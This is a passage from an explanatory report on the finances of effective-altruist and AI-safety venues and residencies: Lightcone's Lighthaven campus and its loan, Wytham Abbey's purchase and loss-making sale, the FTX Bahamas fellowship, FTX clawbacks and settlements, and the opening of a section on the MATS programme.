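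Most participants rated the month highly, and a large majority wanted to come back. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 434* advertised a similar residency in Barcelona for late August and early September 2026.

### The loan and the owner

Tallinn lent the full $16.5 million price of the hotel and about $3.5 million more for construction, bringing the debt to about $20 million. At 5% interest, Lightcone owes $1 million a year, none of which reduces the principal.

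Renovation cost more than the construction loan covered, partly because of mould and water damage. Habryka put the final cost at about $6 million, so roughly $2.5 million must have come from elsewhere. He has said that the project cut into the donations Lightcone received in 2022.

Lightcone's statements imply that it owns the property. It says that it bought the site, pays property tax on it, and would start selling it if the organisation had to close. According to the FTX estate's court complaint, the buyer was a company called Lightcone RG, and a deed of trust in favour of Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company that belongs to Tallinn, secures the loan. A deed of trust works much like a mortgage, so this fits with Lightcone owning the property.

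Lightcone was legally part of the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, when it bought the hotel, and has since become a separate charity. Its accounts now list the venue under Lighthaven LLC, but it is unclear whether that company holds the deed. Habryka has reportedly written that a company of Tallinn's owns all of Lighthaven's equity. Taken literally, this would conflict with the other evidence, but he may have meant that the debt is about as large as the property's value, which he put at around $19 million in 2023. In that case, Lightcone owns the campus but would keep little or nothing after selling it and repaying Tallinn.

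Tallinn is therefore both Lightcone's lender and the main funder of SFF, Lightcone's most important remaining institutional donor. In 2025 Lightcone owed him $2 million for two years' interest, because he had let it postpone a payment. SFF's main round that year recommended $1.31 million for Lightcone's work, so Lightcone may have paid Tallinn more than it received from him.

The loan may not have been a good investment for Tallinn, though. Habryka guessed that Tallinn's other investments had earned 10% to 20% a year, and commercial lenders offered Lightcone poor terms even for a much smaller loan on a neighbouring building. A commercial lender might also have been less willing to wait for interest payments.

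### Income and costs

Habryka expected Lighthaven to need about $1 million a year in donations. It has needed less because demand was much higher than he had planned for. The 2024 figures and the 2025 forecast in the table come from Habryka's 2024 appeal, and the last column comes from Lightcone's accounts a year later.

| | 2024 | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
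| Interest | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Revenue | $1.8 million | $2.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Shortfall | $0.8 million | None | $0.4 million |

Revenue in 2025 was $600,000 higher than forecast, but costs were $1 million higher. Without the loan, Lighthaven would have made a surplus of about $600,000, so donors are in effect helping to pay the interest. About $300,000 of the year's costs was property tax, from which Lightcone has applied for an exemption. If the application succeeds, Lightcone will get that money back and the campus will have nearly broken even.

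The loss of MATS as a client makes 2026 harder to predict. MATS booked the campus for a total of five months in 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, more than a third of the campus's revenue. MATS paid less per day than almost any other client, so Lightcone thinks it will earn more without MATS in the long run. But Lightcone expected revenue to rise by only $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026 because it needed time to find replacements.

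In 2023 Habryka estimated that owning the hotel would cost about $1.15 million a year, or $57 per square foot of indoor space, compared with the roughly $86 Lightcone had been paying at WeWork. As one commenter pointed out, though, WeWork charges extra for short leases and services. Ordinary Berkeley offices were then listed at $39 to $45 per square foot, but they wouldn't have had bedrooms or gardens, and tenants would have had to pay separately for services.

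Habryka's estimate also assumed that upkeep would cost $700,000 a year and that the property's value would rise 5% a year, roughly offsetting the interest. Running costs were far higher, though some of that spending went on staff and improvements that brought in clients. Lightcone can use a rise in the property's value to pay the annual interest only if it sells the property or borrows more against it.

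### The settlement with FTX

Lightcone also received money from FTX between March and October 2022. Some of it was a deposit for the hotel purchase, held by an escrow company. According to Habryka, the deposit was due to go back to FTX around the time the exchange collapsed, and for several weeks the escrow company couldn't reach anyone there to accept it.

The grants were harder to return because Lightcone had already spent the money or committed it in contracts. Lightcone ran out of funds in early 2023 and was in the red until about the third quarter. Habryka says he tried to raise money for FTX's creditors from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing bills. Meanwhile, he did not answer some of the estate's messages, on the advice of the lawyers he interviewed. He now thinks this advice was probably a mistake.

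The estate sued to recover the money, and Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, about half of what it had received in grants. Lightcone spent another 15% of the grants on legal fees. These proportions imply that it received around $3.4 million and kept a little over $1 million.

Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future gifts. Whenever SFF recommends money for Lightcone, Tallinn withholds half, until the withheld money totals $1.29 million. He and Habryka agreed that this lower figure was fairer, given how the negotiations had gone. SFF would have to recommend $2.58 million in total before Lightcone received its full share again. Lightcone doesn't have to repay anything in cash, so the arrangement costs it nothing in a year when Tallinn would have given nothing.

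The arrangement also halved a matching offer for Lightcone's 2026 appeal. SFF had agreed to add 25% to donations of up to $2.6 million, or $650,000 at most. Tallinn withholds half, so the effective rate is 12.5% and Lightcone gets up to $325,000. The other $325,000 counts towards the $1.29 million. Habryka expected a fully successful appeal to nearly finish the repayment, so earlier recommendations must have covered much of the rest.

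Matching doesn't always bring in new money, though. One donor's EA Forum post, *my 2025 donations so far*, lists $100,000 for Lightcone. The donor gave it largely out of respect for Habryka's judgement and hadn't known that SFF would match it.

### Losing the large funders

In 2022 Lightcone's main funders were the FTX Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF. The Future Fund ended when FTX collapsed. Then Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, decided to stop funding a broad area that included Lightcone's work, so Open Philanthropy could no longer direct the couple's money to Lightcone.

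According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might badly damage Moskovitz's reputation, and could not use Good Ventures' money for an organisation that did almost any "rationality community building", even if the case for a grant was based on something else. He says most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong was well worth funding. A year later he wrote that the grantmaker, by then called Coefficient Giving, still seemed to have Lightcone on some kind of blacklist.

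Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, confirmed part of this. Rose thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety, and that people who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably rank Lightcone among their best donation options. But because Good Ventures had left the area, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to continue its support, and Rose wasn't sure what it would have decided. Rose had no strong view on Lighthaven, and guessed that extra money would achieve less at Lightcone than at many other grantees, partly because users write most of LessWrong's content.

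Habryka and Rose agree that the grants ended because the foundation withdrew, not because Lightcone was evaluated poorly. They differ on what would have happened otherwise. Habryka tends to write as though Lightcone had passed the evaluation and then lost the money for political reasons, while Rose says nobody finished the evaluation. Rose's account seems safer to rely on, since Rose would have helped make the decision.

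SFF still supports Lightcone, but about half of its recommenders usually have to recuse themselves because they are friends with the staff. Habryka reasonably objects that this puts well-connected organisations at a large disadvantage. Without recusals, however, evaluators could send money to their friends, and Lightcone, which helped build the S-process software, has more friends among them than most applicants do.

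Habryka helps manage the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety work among other things, so for years Lightcone didn't apply to it or to the related EA Infrastructure Fund. The EA Infrastructure Fund did give Lightcone a grant in 2025, but he doubts its new leadership will give another.

Individuals have replaced some of the lost money. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each in 2023, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000. Lightcone's annual spending still fell from about $8 million to $3 million. Lightcone sought $3 million in its appeal at the end of 2024 and raised just over $2 million.

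Habryka sees advantages in raising money from a broad group of donors. He thinks that people who have benefited from LessWrong and Lighthaven know more about them than a distant philanthropist who relies on several layers of advisers. But Lightcone has to persuade these donors again every year. When its next appeal opened in late 2025, it had less than a month's money in the bank.

### The 2026 fundraiser

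Habryka expected to close Lightcone and begin selling Lighthaven if the appeal raised less than about $1.4 million. With $1.4 million, Lightcone could survive by borrowing against the house it owns next door. It needed about $2 million to carry on as before and hoped for $3 million.

Some readers thought Lightcone should ask for less. During the previous appeal, one calculated that six staff cost an average of about $230,000 each and suggested halving their pay. The same reader thought Lighthaven should charge regular clients almost as much as they would be willing to pay, since they would lose the venue if Lightcone failed. Habryka says staff earn roughly 70% of what they could make in industry, or less, because their pay hasn't risen for some time. Another reader would have happily funded Lighthaven but not LessWrong, and wanted Lightcone to split up. Habryka has said donors can't really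 choose between the two, because the same small team works on both.

By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page showed $1,457,155 towards the $2 million goal, just above the level at which Habryka had expected to close. The true total may well be higher, since Lightcone invited people with large or unusual gifts to contact it directly, and the page may not include SFF's matching money.

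Lighthaven was still hosting events in the autumn of 2026, so Lightcone has avoided the sale that Habryka warned of. Its finances remain fragile, and another $1 million in interest is normally due each November. Habryka had hoped that Anthropic's stock market debut would bring new donors, but employees can't yet sell much of their stock. He has also described Lightcone as relatively adversarial towards AI companies, which may discourage some of those employees from donating.

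## Wytham Abbey near Oxford

Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a 27-bedroom manor house, in April 2022, seven months before Lightcone bought Lighthaven. Lightcone borrowed the money for Lighthaven, whereas Effective Ventures bought the abbey with grants and so had no interest to pay. Nearly all of the grant money came from the billionaires Moskovitz and Tuna, through Good Ventures.

Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) reports that the house cost £14,976,340. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £17.3 million to buy, renovate and run it, which left about £2.3 million for repairs and running costs. Good Ventures gives a final figure of £17,324,697 for the grants. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had proposed the project, and his wife also committed a small part of the cost to show that they shared the risk.

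The £17 million for the abbey came from a non-crypto source (Civil Society, *Crypto-backed charity plans closure and £17m Oxford property sale*, 2024). Some reports describe Effective Ventures as "crypto-backed" because FTX had funded some of the charity's other work and the charity later repaid money to the FTX estate.

The house dates from about 1480 and is Grade I listed, the strictest protection for historic buildings in England. The University of Oxford once divided it into 14 flats, and a couple later turned it back into a family home. According to the sale listing on Zoopla, it has 27,292 square feet of space and 23 acres of land.

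### The venues it resembled

Open Philanthropy said the abbey was modelled on venues funded by the Rockefeller and Brocher Foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation's Bellagio Center, on Lake Como in Italy, holds small conferences and houses scholars, artists and policy specialists for residencies of about a month. The Brocher Foundation has a similar venue beside Lake Geneva for people studying the ethical, legal and social effects of medical research. Mathematicians have the Oberwolfach institute in Germany's Black Forest, where invited researchers meet for a week at a time and small groups can stay longer for joint projects.

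Unlike Oberwolfach and Bellagio, Wytham Abbey hosted only meetings, not longer residencies. It also had much less time to prove itself, with enough money for about two years before its main funder would decide whether to continue. Oberwolfach has existed since 1944 and relies mostly on public money, and the Rockefeller Foundation has owned Bellagio since 1959.

### What happened there

The charity wanted to hold educational conferences and give researchers a place to work together on globally important problems. It tested the house with seven groups in the first three months. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) describes about 30 workshops and conferences over the next year. In that time the project hired a manager, a house manager, a chef and an events worker, and repaired the wiring, heating, fire safety systems and drains.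 Like the EA Hotel, the house needed roof work.

The charity hoped to hold about 40 events in the following year but held about 20, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). In March 2024, it decided to close the project and sell the house. The project's operating funds were due to run out at the end of April.

Guests came in groups, slept at the abbey during events, and left when the events ended. The planning permission granted in July 2023 covered a research and residential conference centre and allowed part of the house to remain an ordinary residence. Staff may have lived there, but the charity never described a programme for resident researchers.

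It is also unclear how much of the work concerned AI safety, because the charity reported how many events it held but didn't break them down by subject. Open Philanthropy paid for the abbey as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. One AI safety event was a private retreat in 2023, which the Alignment of Complex Systems research group organised for AI alignment researchers and people who study active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act. The group's leader thought the retreat had attracted some of the best people from both fields and had helped the group's research.

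| Year to June | Events | Spending, including depreciation | Fall in value recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 trial groups | £373,023 | — |
| 2023 | About 30 | £1,993,631 | — |
| 2024 | About 20 | £1,115,313 | — |
| 2025 | None | £338,253 | £8,593,798 |

The project cost about £12.4 million over the four years, or roughly £218,000 per event. Most of this cost came from the fall in the house's value. Depreciation, an accounting charge that spreads the cost of a building over its useful life, accounts for about £150,000 a year from 2023.

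### The case for owning a venue

Claire Zabel, who investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy, explained the reasoning in late 2022. Her team had surveyed about 200 people involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the long-term future, often by reducing the risk of human extinction. Many said that in-person events had strongly influenced them, especially events where newcomers met people already working in the field. The survey is some evidence that good events matter, but it probably missed people whom similar events had put off, and it doesn't show that a charity should own the building where they are held.

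The argument for owning a venue was practical. Open Philanthropy was supporting dozens of events a year, and suitable venues were often booked up months ahead. Organisers sometimes discovered a problem with a hired venue only after the guests had arrived, and a few had to move mid-event. A permanent site would save staff from learning a new layout and moving equipment each time. A site near Oxford would also attract busy people who lived there.

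Zabel said that hiring a venue near one of the main EA hubs often cost between $30,000 and $100,000 per event, or about £22,000 to £75,000 at the exchange rate for the grant. Open Philanthropy thought of the net cost of the purchase as a few million dollars, because Effective Ventures could sell the house later and use the proceeds in place of future grants. Zabel's team thought the charity might lose money overall but was unlikely to lose most of its investment.

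Whether the abbey saved money can be roughly checked against the hire costs. Excluding depreciation, it cost about £61,000 per event to run in 2022/23 and about £48,000 in 2023/24, both within the range for hired venues. But the charity could have invested the £15 million instead. At a 4% return, it would have earned £600,000 a year, equal to £20,000 per event in 2022/23 and £30,000 in 2023/24. Including this lost income, the total is about £80,000 per event in both years, slightly above the top of the range.

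This is slightly unfair to the abbey, because its running costs included a chef, event staff and one-off repairs. At 2022/23 costs, 40 events a year would have cost about £61,000 each. Owning a venue could have made financial sense if the charity had kept it busy and later sold it for about what it paid.

Effective Ventures put Wytham Abbey on the market in May 2024 for £15 million, roughly what it had paid. It cut the asking price to £5.95 million in August 2025 and then sold the house for about that amount, losing about 60% of the purchase price.

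The charity blamed a weaker market for country estates. That is probably only part of the explanation, since Effective Ventures also sold Lakeside, a smaller property in Oxford, for £1.2 million, only about 14% below its book value. Few buyers want a 15th-century mansion with 27 bedrooms, and its listed status limits what they can do with it. An ordinary building might have been a safer investment, though perhaps less attractive for retreats.

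### One person on both sides of the grant

Zabel was a trustee of Effective Ventures when she assessed its funding request on Open Philanthropy's behalf. Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the project, was also a trustee at the time.

Zabel told critics that large funders often place someone on the boards of organisations they support. She was an unpaid trustee, and the leaders of both organisations knew about her two roles. Others pointed out that she would not gain personally from the grant and that a board seat helped her understand the charity better than an application would. Start-up investors often join boards for the same reason.

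A conflict of interest can exist without personal gain. A trustee must act in the charity's interests, and a £17 million grant may serve those interests even when the funder has better uses for the money. One critic, who had worked in charities for 12 years, asked why someone else at Open Philanthropy couldn't have investigated the grant. A defender of the arrangement answered that Open Philanthropy would then have lost Zabel's inside knowledge.

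A reasonable compromise would have been for a colleague to investigate the grant and ask Zabel questions, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with recused evaluators. Open Philanthropy would have kept most of the benefit of her knowledge while getting a more independent judgement.

A different investigator might not have prevented the purchase. Zabel's team already worried that the house would be expensive to repair and maintain, that the process was moving too fast, that no one had thought carefully enough about which events would take place there, and that Cotton-Barratt was driving the project but didn't want to run it. Open Philanthropy went ahead partly because money for reducing existential risk seemed plentiful in November 2021, when it committed the funds. It was also experimenting with being more willing to fund projects that were ready to start. A different investigator would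 have worked under the same policy, but might have pressed harder for an independent estimate of the resale value.

Open Philanthropy usually aimed to publish a grant within three months of the first payment, but it had not published the grant for the abbey when people began arguing about it in late 2022. Zabel blamed a backlog. The Charity Commission's *Accounts and annual returns Effective Ventures Foundation* shows that the charity filed its annual return for the year of the purchase in October 2023, 159 days late and about 18 months after it bought the house.

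The two organisations continued to overlap. Eli Rose, the Open Philanthropy employee who had worked on grants to Lightcone, joined the charity's board in February 2024. Zabel left it on 28 March, the month of the decision to sell. The charity disclosed that both had significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's decisions about funding its projects. It is unclear whether either voted on the sale.

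### Why Open Philanthropy withdrew

Under the original terms of the grant, Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures would review the project over time. If it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives, Effective Ventures would sell the house and spend the proceeds on its own operations.

Max Daniel carried out that review for Open Philanthropy and recommended that it stop funding the project and that Effective Ventures sell the house. He considered three benefits:

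- Some groups would have met anyway and saved the cost of hiring a venue.
- Some events happened only because the abbey was available.
- Some events went better there, perhaps because guests stayed overnight or liked the quiet setting.

Daniel compared these benefits with the running costs and concluded that the abbey fell clearly short of Open Philanthropy's new standard for funding. It would have comfortably met the standard used before November 2022. The collapse of FTX had removed a large source of money for similar work, so each grant had to do more good to be worth making. Daniel thought the abbey's costs might fall and its benefits grow, which made the decision about its future closer, but he wasn't optimistic enough to recommend more money.

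He then considered whether the charity should keep the house and look for another funder. He compared the likely returns on property and shares, and concluded that keeping the house would cost too much.

Cotton-Barratt admitted that he had underestimated the cost of staff and maintenance, and that the house had hosted fewer excellent events than he had hoped. He still thought the project was improving. He guessed that continuing to fund it would look unwise by 2026 but wise by the early 2030s. Open Philanthropy could reasonably decline to wait that long, especially as many of the people who would use the house expect AI to change the world within a few years.

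Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive when it approved the grant, said in 2024 that he had been wrong not to object. His regret was about reputation. He had assumed that the purchase posed little risk to Open Philanthropy itself, and had missed how an "effective altruist castle" could become a symbol of hypocrisy and hurt people who had nothing to do with it. He didn't think the grant was a mistake merely because it had fallen below the new standard. He argued that a funder whose expected resources suddenly halve will always regret some earlier spending, and that one with no such regrets was probably too cautious.

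### Whether the sale wasted money

Habryka objected when Effective Ventures announced the sale. He predicted that the house would either stand empty for years or sell at a very large discount. He also suspected that Open Philanthropy cared more about its image than about cost-effectiveness. He thought Effective Ventures should at least keep holding events there until it found a buyer.

The leader of the Alignment of Complex Systems group also complained that critics of the abbey rarely objected when EA organisations hired venues, even ones that cost more per person. If that is true, selling the house might improve appearances without saving any money.

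Daniel disputed the claim that reputation had driven the decision. He ranked it among his ten most important considerations but not among the top three. It mattered mainly because some organisations might avoid the abbey so as not to be associated with it, which would make it less useful. But he acknowledged that senior staff, and possibly Moskovitz and Tuna, would have looked unusually closely at any recommendation to continue. He expected a higher risk of rejection than normal, and this probably made him less willing to spend time looking for ways to save the project. Reputation may therefore have influenced the decision more than his ranking suggests.

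Others thought reputation was a legitimate concern. The abbey made it harder for people to defend EA to outsiders, and it may have annoyed organisers whose budgets had shrunk. Donors are also free to stop funding something that embarrasses them. These are fair points, but a movement that promises to follow the evidence has more to lose than most if people start to think it abandons useful projects because they look bad.

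Habryka was right about the discount, and the house did stand empty for about a year and a half. His suggestion to keep using it also holds up fairly well. Excluding depreciation, Effective Ventures spent about £190,000 on the empty house in 2024/25, compared with about £960,000 on running it the year before. Hosting about 20 events therefore cost around £770,000 extra, or £39,000 each, which is in the lower half of the range for hired venues. By then the charity's capital was tied up whether or not anyone used the rooms. Open Philanthropy could still have refused to pay, because it doubted the events were worth their running costs, and advance bookings might have delayed a sale.

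The argument for keeping the house until prices recovered is weaker. If the charity could earn 5% a year on £6 million elsewhere, and had to spend another £190,000 a year on upkeep, the price would have had to rise by about 8% a year to break even. The sale also does not look especially rushed, since the charity asked for £15 million for well over a year. But it then cut the price by 60% in one step, on the advice of property experts, so it is hard to know whether someone would have paid £8 million.

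Effective Ventures completed the sale of Wytham Abbey in November 2025 for £6 million, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). Some sources date the sale to February 2026, probably because Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported it that month, after the charity had published its accounts. The article gives the price as £5.95 million, which was the final asking price.

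Effective Ventures first said that the proceeds would go to high-impact charities, but later said it would use some of the money for its general costs, as the grant terms allowed. Open Philanthropy gave Effective Ventures about £7.1 million in the year to June 2025, so £6 million could replace most of a year's grants. But Effective Ventures has been turning its projects into independent organisations since late 2023 and expects to close, so it won't need the money to operate for long.

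## The FTX fellowship in the Bahamas

FTX set up its own live-in community, though it did not pay for Wytham Abbey. In October 2021, a month after moving its headquarters to the Bahamas, the company invited effective altruists to live and work there for up to six months through the FTX Foundation. The foundation got most of its money from Bankman-Fried, so the term "billionaire-funded" fully applies here, at least until he lost his fortune.

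### What fellows received

The FTX Foundation's *FTX EA Fellowships* (2021) offered each fellow travel to and from the Bahamas, housing, a desk in a shared EA office and a $10,000 stipend. Applicants had to already have an EA job or project they could do from the islands. The foundation planned to accept 10 to 25 people in the first round, starting in January 2022.

The stipend was meant as spending money, not a salary. It came to about $1,670 a month over a six-month stay, slightly more than the EA Hotel's stated 2026 budget for housing and feeding a resident. But fellows without an employer still needed an income. In the comments on the FTX Foundation announcement, David Manheim advised them to apply to EA Funds, a separate grantmaker, saying FTX wasn't the best judge of EA projects.

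Commenters disagreed about how much $10,000 would buy in the Bahamas. Linch, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, had heard from a friend that groceries and restaurants cost 20% to 50% more there than in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another commenter found a website that put Nassau's grocery prices about 22% below San Francisco's. Linch offered to try to cover the difference for any fellow who couldn't afford to go, with Linch's own money if necessary.

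### Who came

Caroline Ellison answered most of the questions about selection. She ran Alameda Research, the trading firm that Bankman-Fried had founded before FTX. She described the fellowship as a bit experimental and said it might suit, for example, PhD students who could work remotely, organisers of EA groups who wanted to spend time together, and startup founders who wanted a break from their routines. The foundation interviewed some applicants. Linch said that the head of a billion-dollar trading firm, presumably Ellison, was personally reviewing applications.

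There seems to be no public list or count of the fellows. The range of 10 to 25 was only a plan, and Ellison later said the number and quality of applications had pleasantly surprised the foundation, so the first group may have been larger.

It is also unclear how many fellows worked on AI safety. Some probably did, since many people in EA considered it a top priority, but neither the announcement nor Ellison's examples mentioned AI, so the fellowship is best thought of as a general EA residency. Yudkowsky asked when would be a good time to visit, and Ellison suggested February to April.

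### A community near its donor

The foundation wanted to support useful work and to start an EA community in the Bahamas. When a commenter asked why there, Ellison said FTX had moved mainly because the country had clear and friendly rules for cryptocurrency. She thought EA could become fairly influential in such a small country if enough people came. She also liked the beaches, the low taxes and the easy travel to the United States, though she admitted that housing was expensive and crime was high.

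Linch thought a community beside the richest company in EA was a reasonable bet, and believed EA needed good strategy and people to carry it out more than it needed small donations or good publicity. A friend of Linch's had visited FTX and spoke very highly of it. David Reinstein, another commenter, liked the idea of bringing remote teams together for three to six months of intensive work.

Most of this praise came from people who hadn't yet lived there. Few fellows seem to have published accounts of what they achieved, so it is hard to tell whether the stay improved anyone's work.

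Living near the donor also gave fellows good reason to be tactful about FTX, which was their host and perhaps the funder of their next project. Fortune (2022) reported that the foundation's board consisted of Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, who all held senior positions in Bankman-Fried's companies. There is no evidence that the foundation punished anyone for criticising FTX.

### Worries before the collapse

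Ian David Moss worried that the newcomers and local people would barely interact, as sometimes happens between a university and its town. Another commenter thought this could become a serious problem if many EAs settled permanently and tried to influence local politics, and suggested inviting Bahamian students and young professionals to events from the start. Ellison's hopes of influence and FTX's spending on property made these concerns more pressing. The company and its leaders bought at least 19 properties worth $121 million, according to a separate Fortune article (2022).

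Others thought the fellowship looked bad. One commenter called it "insanely tone-deaf" for a movement that claimed to be morally serious to send people to work remotely in the Bahamas. In *Behind the scenes of how 'effective altruism' went to die*, Chow (2024) later similarly contrasted a philosophy of giving money away with a company that seemed only to spend it. A defender of the fellowship replied that the wider EA community hadn't chosen it and that FTX could do what it liked with its own money. This was fair at the time, but it later emerged that FTX had been spending its customers' money too.

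Public comments may understate how uneasy people were. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, the writer recalls drafting a critical post about six months before FTX collapsed, when money was pouring into EA and standards for funding seemed to be falling. The writer never published it and now regrets that. The same feelings have returned with the prospect of large donations from Anthropic's staff, although the writer considers Anthropic a legitimate company and doesn't suspect fraud.

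People also knew that EA depended heavily on FTX. In May 2022, the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of the movement, wrote in *EA and the current funding situation* that funding could fall sharply over the next five years, "especially if FTX crashes", though he expected it to grow on average.

### November 2022

In early November 2022, FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money. The exchange couldn't pay them all, because it had let Alameda use billions of dollars of their deposits. FTX, Alameda and their affiliates, 134 entities in total, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

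MacAskill was also on the team of the FTX Future Fund, the part of the foundation that made most of its AI safety grants. The whole team resigned the day before the bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about whether the business behind the money was legitimate. They expected that many grants the fund had promised would go unpaid.

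Charities scrambled to replace millions of dollars, according to Deccan Herald's *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement*. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts on the EA Forum as Molly, wrote in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that some recipients needed to know whether they could pay their rent or whether their organisation still existed.

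It isn't clear that any fellows lost their housing. Ellison had expected the most people to be in the Bahamas between late January and late May, and a six-month stay that began in January would have ended by July. In June someone asked whether the fellowships were still running and apparently got no answer. Almost all of FTX's own employees had left the island by the time a reporter visited for *What Kind of Mess Did SBF Leave Behind in the Bahamas*.

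If FTX had failed in March instead, fellows could have lost their room, office, stipend and flight home in the same week. Those whose regular salary came from a Future Fund grant would have lost that too. A resident of the EA Hotel is also at risk if a big donor leaves, but the charity owns its buildings and usually gets a few months' warning.

Some people had reason to distrust Bankman-Fried long before this. About half of Alameda's staff left in 2018. In the comments on the resignation statement by Beckstead and colleagues, one of the staff who left recalled that Bankman-Fried flagrantly disregarded legal safeguards and believed rules didn't apply to him. Another former employee disputed parts of the story and denied any elaborate conspiracy.

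Even a careful applicant probably couldn't have discovered the fraud from such stories, but the danger of relying on one fortune was visible without them. *How could we have avoided this*, a list of warning signs compiled after the collapse, includes both the departures from Alameda and Bankman-Fried's very large share of EA's total wealth.

### Why an honest recipient may have to return a gift

When a company goes bankrupt, the court puts its remaining property into an estate, which pays the company's creditors. The estate can also attempt a clawback, which means recovering some of the money the company paid out before it failed.

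Suppose an exchange owes its customers $100 million and has $60 million left, after giving $10 million to a charity when it was already unable to cover its debts. The customers would get back 60 cents for each dollar they are owed, or 70 cents if the charity returned the gift. The customers did nothing wrong, and the charity may not have either, but the law generally puts people the company owed ahead of people who received its gifts.

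American bankruptcy law allows two main kinds of claim:

- A preference claim covers payments in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. It is meant to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors first. For FTX, the period began around the middle of August 2022.
- A fraudulent conveyance claim reaches back two years, and some state laws reach further. The estate can show either that the company meant to cheat its creditors, or that it received too little in return for the money while it was insolvent. The recipient doesn't have to have known about any of this.

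Molly expected the estate to ask for money back from people paid in the last 90 days. A commenter had heard from lawyers that preference claims were very unlikely to succeed against Future Fund grantees. One likely reason is that these claims normally concern payments made to settle an existing debt, which gifts often don't do. Fraudulent conveyance was the bigger danger for charities, because a donor gets little of financial value in return for a grant. Another commenter suggested, somewhat cynically, that FTX had received a better reputation in return. That argument would be hard to win, because a good reputation does little to repay customers once the company has failed.

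Sending the money through a foundation doesn't necessarily protect the charity either. An estate can sometimes pursue later recipients, and the usual defence covers only those who gave something of value for the money in good faith.

People with unpaid grants could claim the money from the estate if they had a binding agreement. They would be unsecured creditors, meaning that no particular property guaranteed their claim, and Molly warned that there might be nothing left for them. A charity that had received half of a grant could therefore face a demand to return that half while it waited for the rest, which might never come.

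The estate used a second law firm for low-value claims, as Molly explained in *FTX Examiner Report*, so small recipients couldn't assume it would ignore them. Once served with a lawsuit, recipients usually had about 30 days to respond, according to the law firm Morris James (2024), and risked losing by default if they didn't.

The estate had until November 2024 to sue grant recipients, which left many of them unsure for two years whether they could spend their grants. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that recipients should now be safe unless the estate sued them by the deadline or they signed an agreement to extend it.

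### Effective Ventures pays back $27 million

Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that it would pay the estate nearly $27 million, the full amount its British and American charities had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. All of the money had arrived within the two-year period, so the estate could pursue it without showing that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud.

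It may seem odd to settle for the full amount, since a trial could hardly have ended much worse. But a court can add interest, and the charity would have had to pay its own lawyers. Suppose that fighting the claim would have cost $3 million in legal fees, and that losing would have added $4 million in interest, which is about 5% a year for three years. With a 77% chance of losing, the average cost of a trial would be:

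0.77 × ($27 million + $4 million) + $3 million ≈ $27 million

On these invented figures, a trial would have been cheaper on average only if the charity's chance of winning was above 23%. Even then, trustees might reasonably have preferred a certain loss to several years of uncertainty. Donors may also hesitate to support a charity if their gifts could go to someone else's creditors. Some people at Effective Ventures may also have thought that the money belonged to FTX's customers.

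A charity with less money may get better settlement terms, because an estate gains little by winning a judgment that the charity can't pay. This may partly explain why Lightcone settled for only about half of its grants.

### What charities changed

The break-up of Effective Ventures was the largest change. Its projects included the careers service 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The projects had saved on administration by sharing legal entities, but this meant a large claim over one project's grants could threaten the others. Separate charities are better protected from one another's legal problems, though they can still fail together if they share a donor.

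The charity also had to deal with conflicts of interest. Nick Beckstead, who led the Future Fund, and MacAskill were trustees of Effective Ventures when FTX collapsed. They stepped back from the charity's decisions about FTX, and both later left its boards.

Other organisations changed less. Anne Nganga, who ran a three-month EA residency in Zanzibar in early 2023, expected more scrutiny after FTX but kept to the original plans, according to *Update from the EA residency in Zanzibar*. The head of a technology company paid for the residency, so it too relied on one business leader. Hosts in this position could ask the donor to pay for the whole stay, including flights home, before anyone arrives. The money might still be clawed back, but residents would be less likely to be stranded halfway through.

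## MATS: a selective programme that houses its researchers

MATS also gets nearly all its money from one couple's fortune, but it has outlasted the FTX fellowship by about four years. It began in late 2021 with five researchers nominated by an early online course on AI safety. In 2026 it planned three intakes, with about 120 people in the summer one. The name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security.

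Ryan Kidd, who took part in that first intake, is now one of MATS's two executive directors. He described how the programme works in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. MATS has sponsored the podcast, so the interviewer was probably friendlier than most of Kidd's critics would have been.

### What fellows receive

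The main programme usually lasts 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, at 40 hours a week. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total, plus travel, housing, office space, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. Fellows are not employees, and they may owe tax on the stipend. Lighthaven hosted several earlier intakes.

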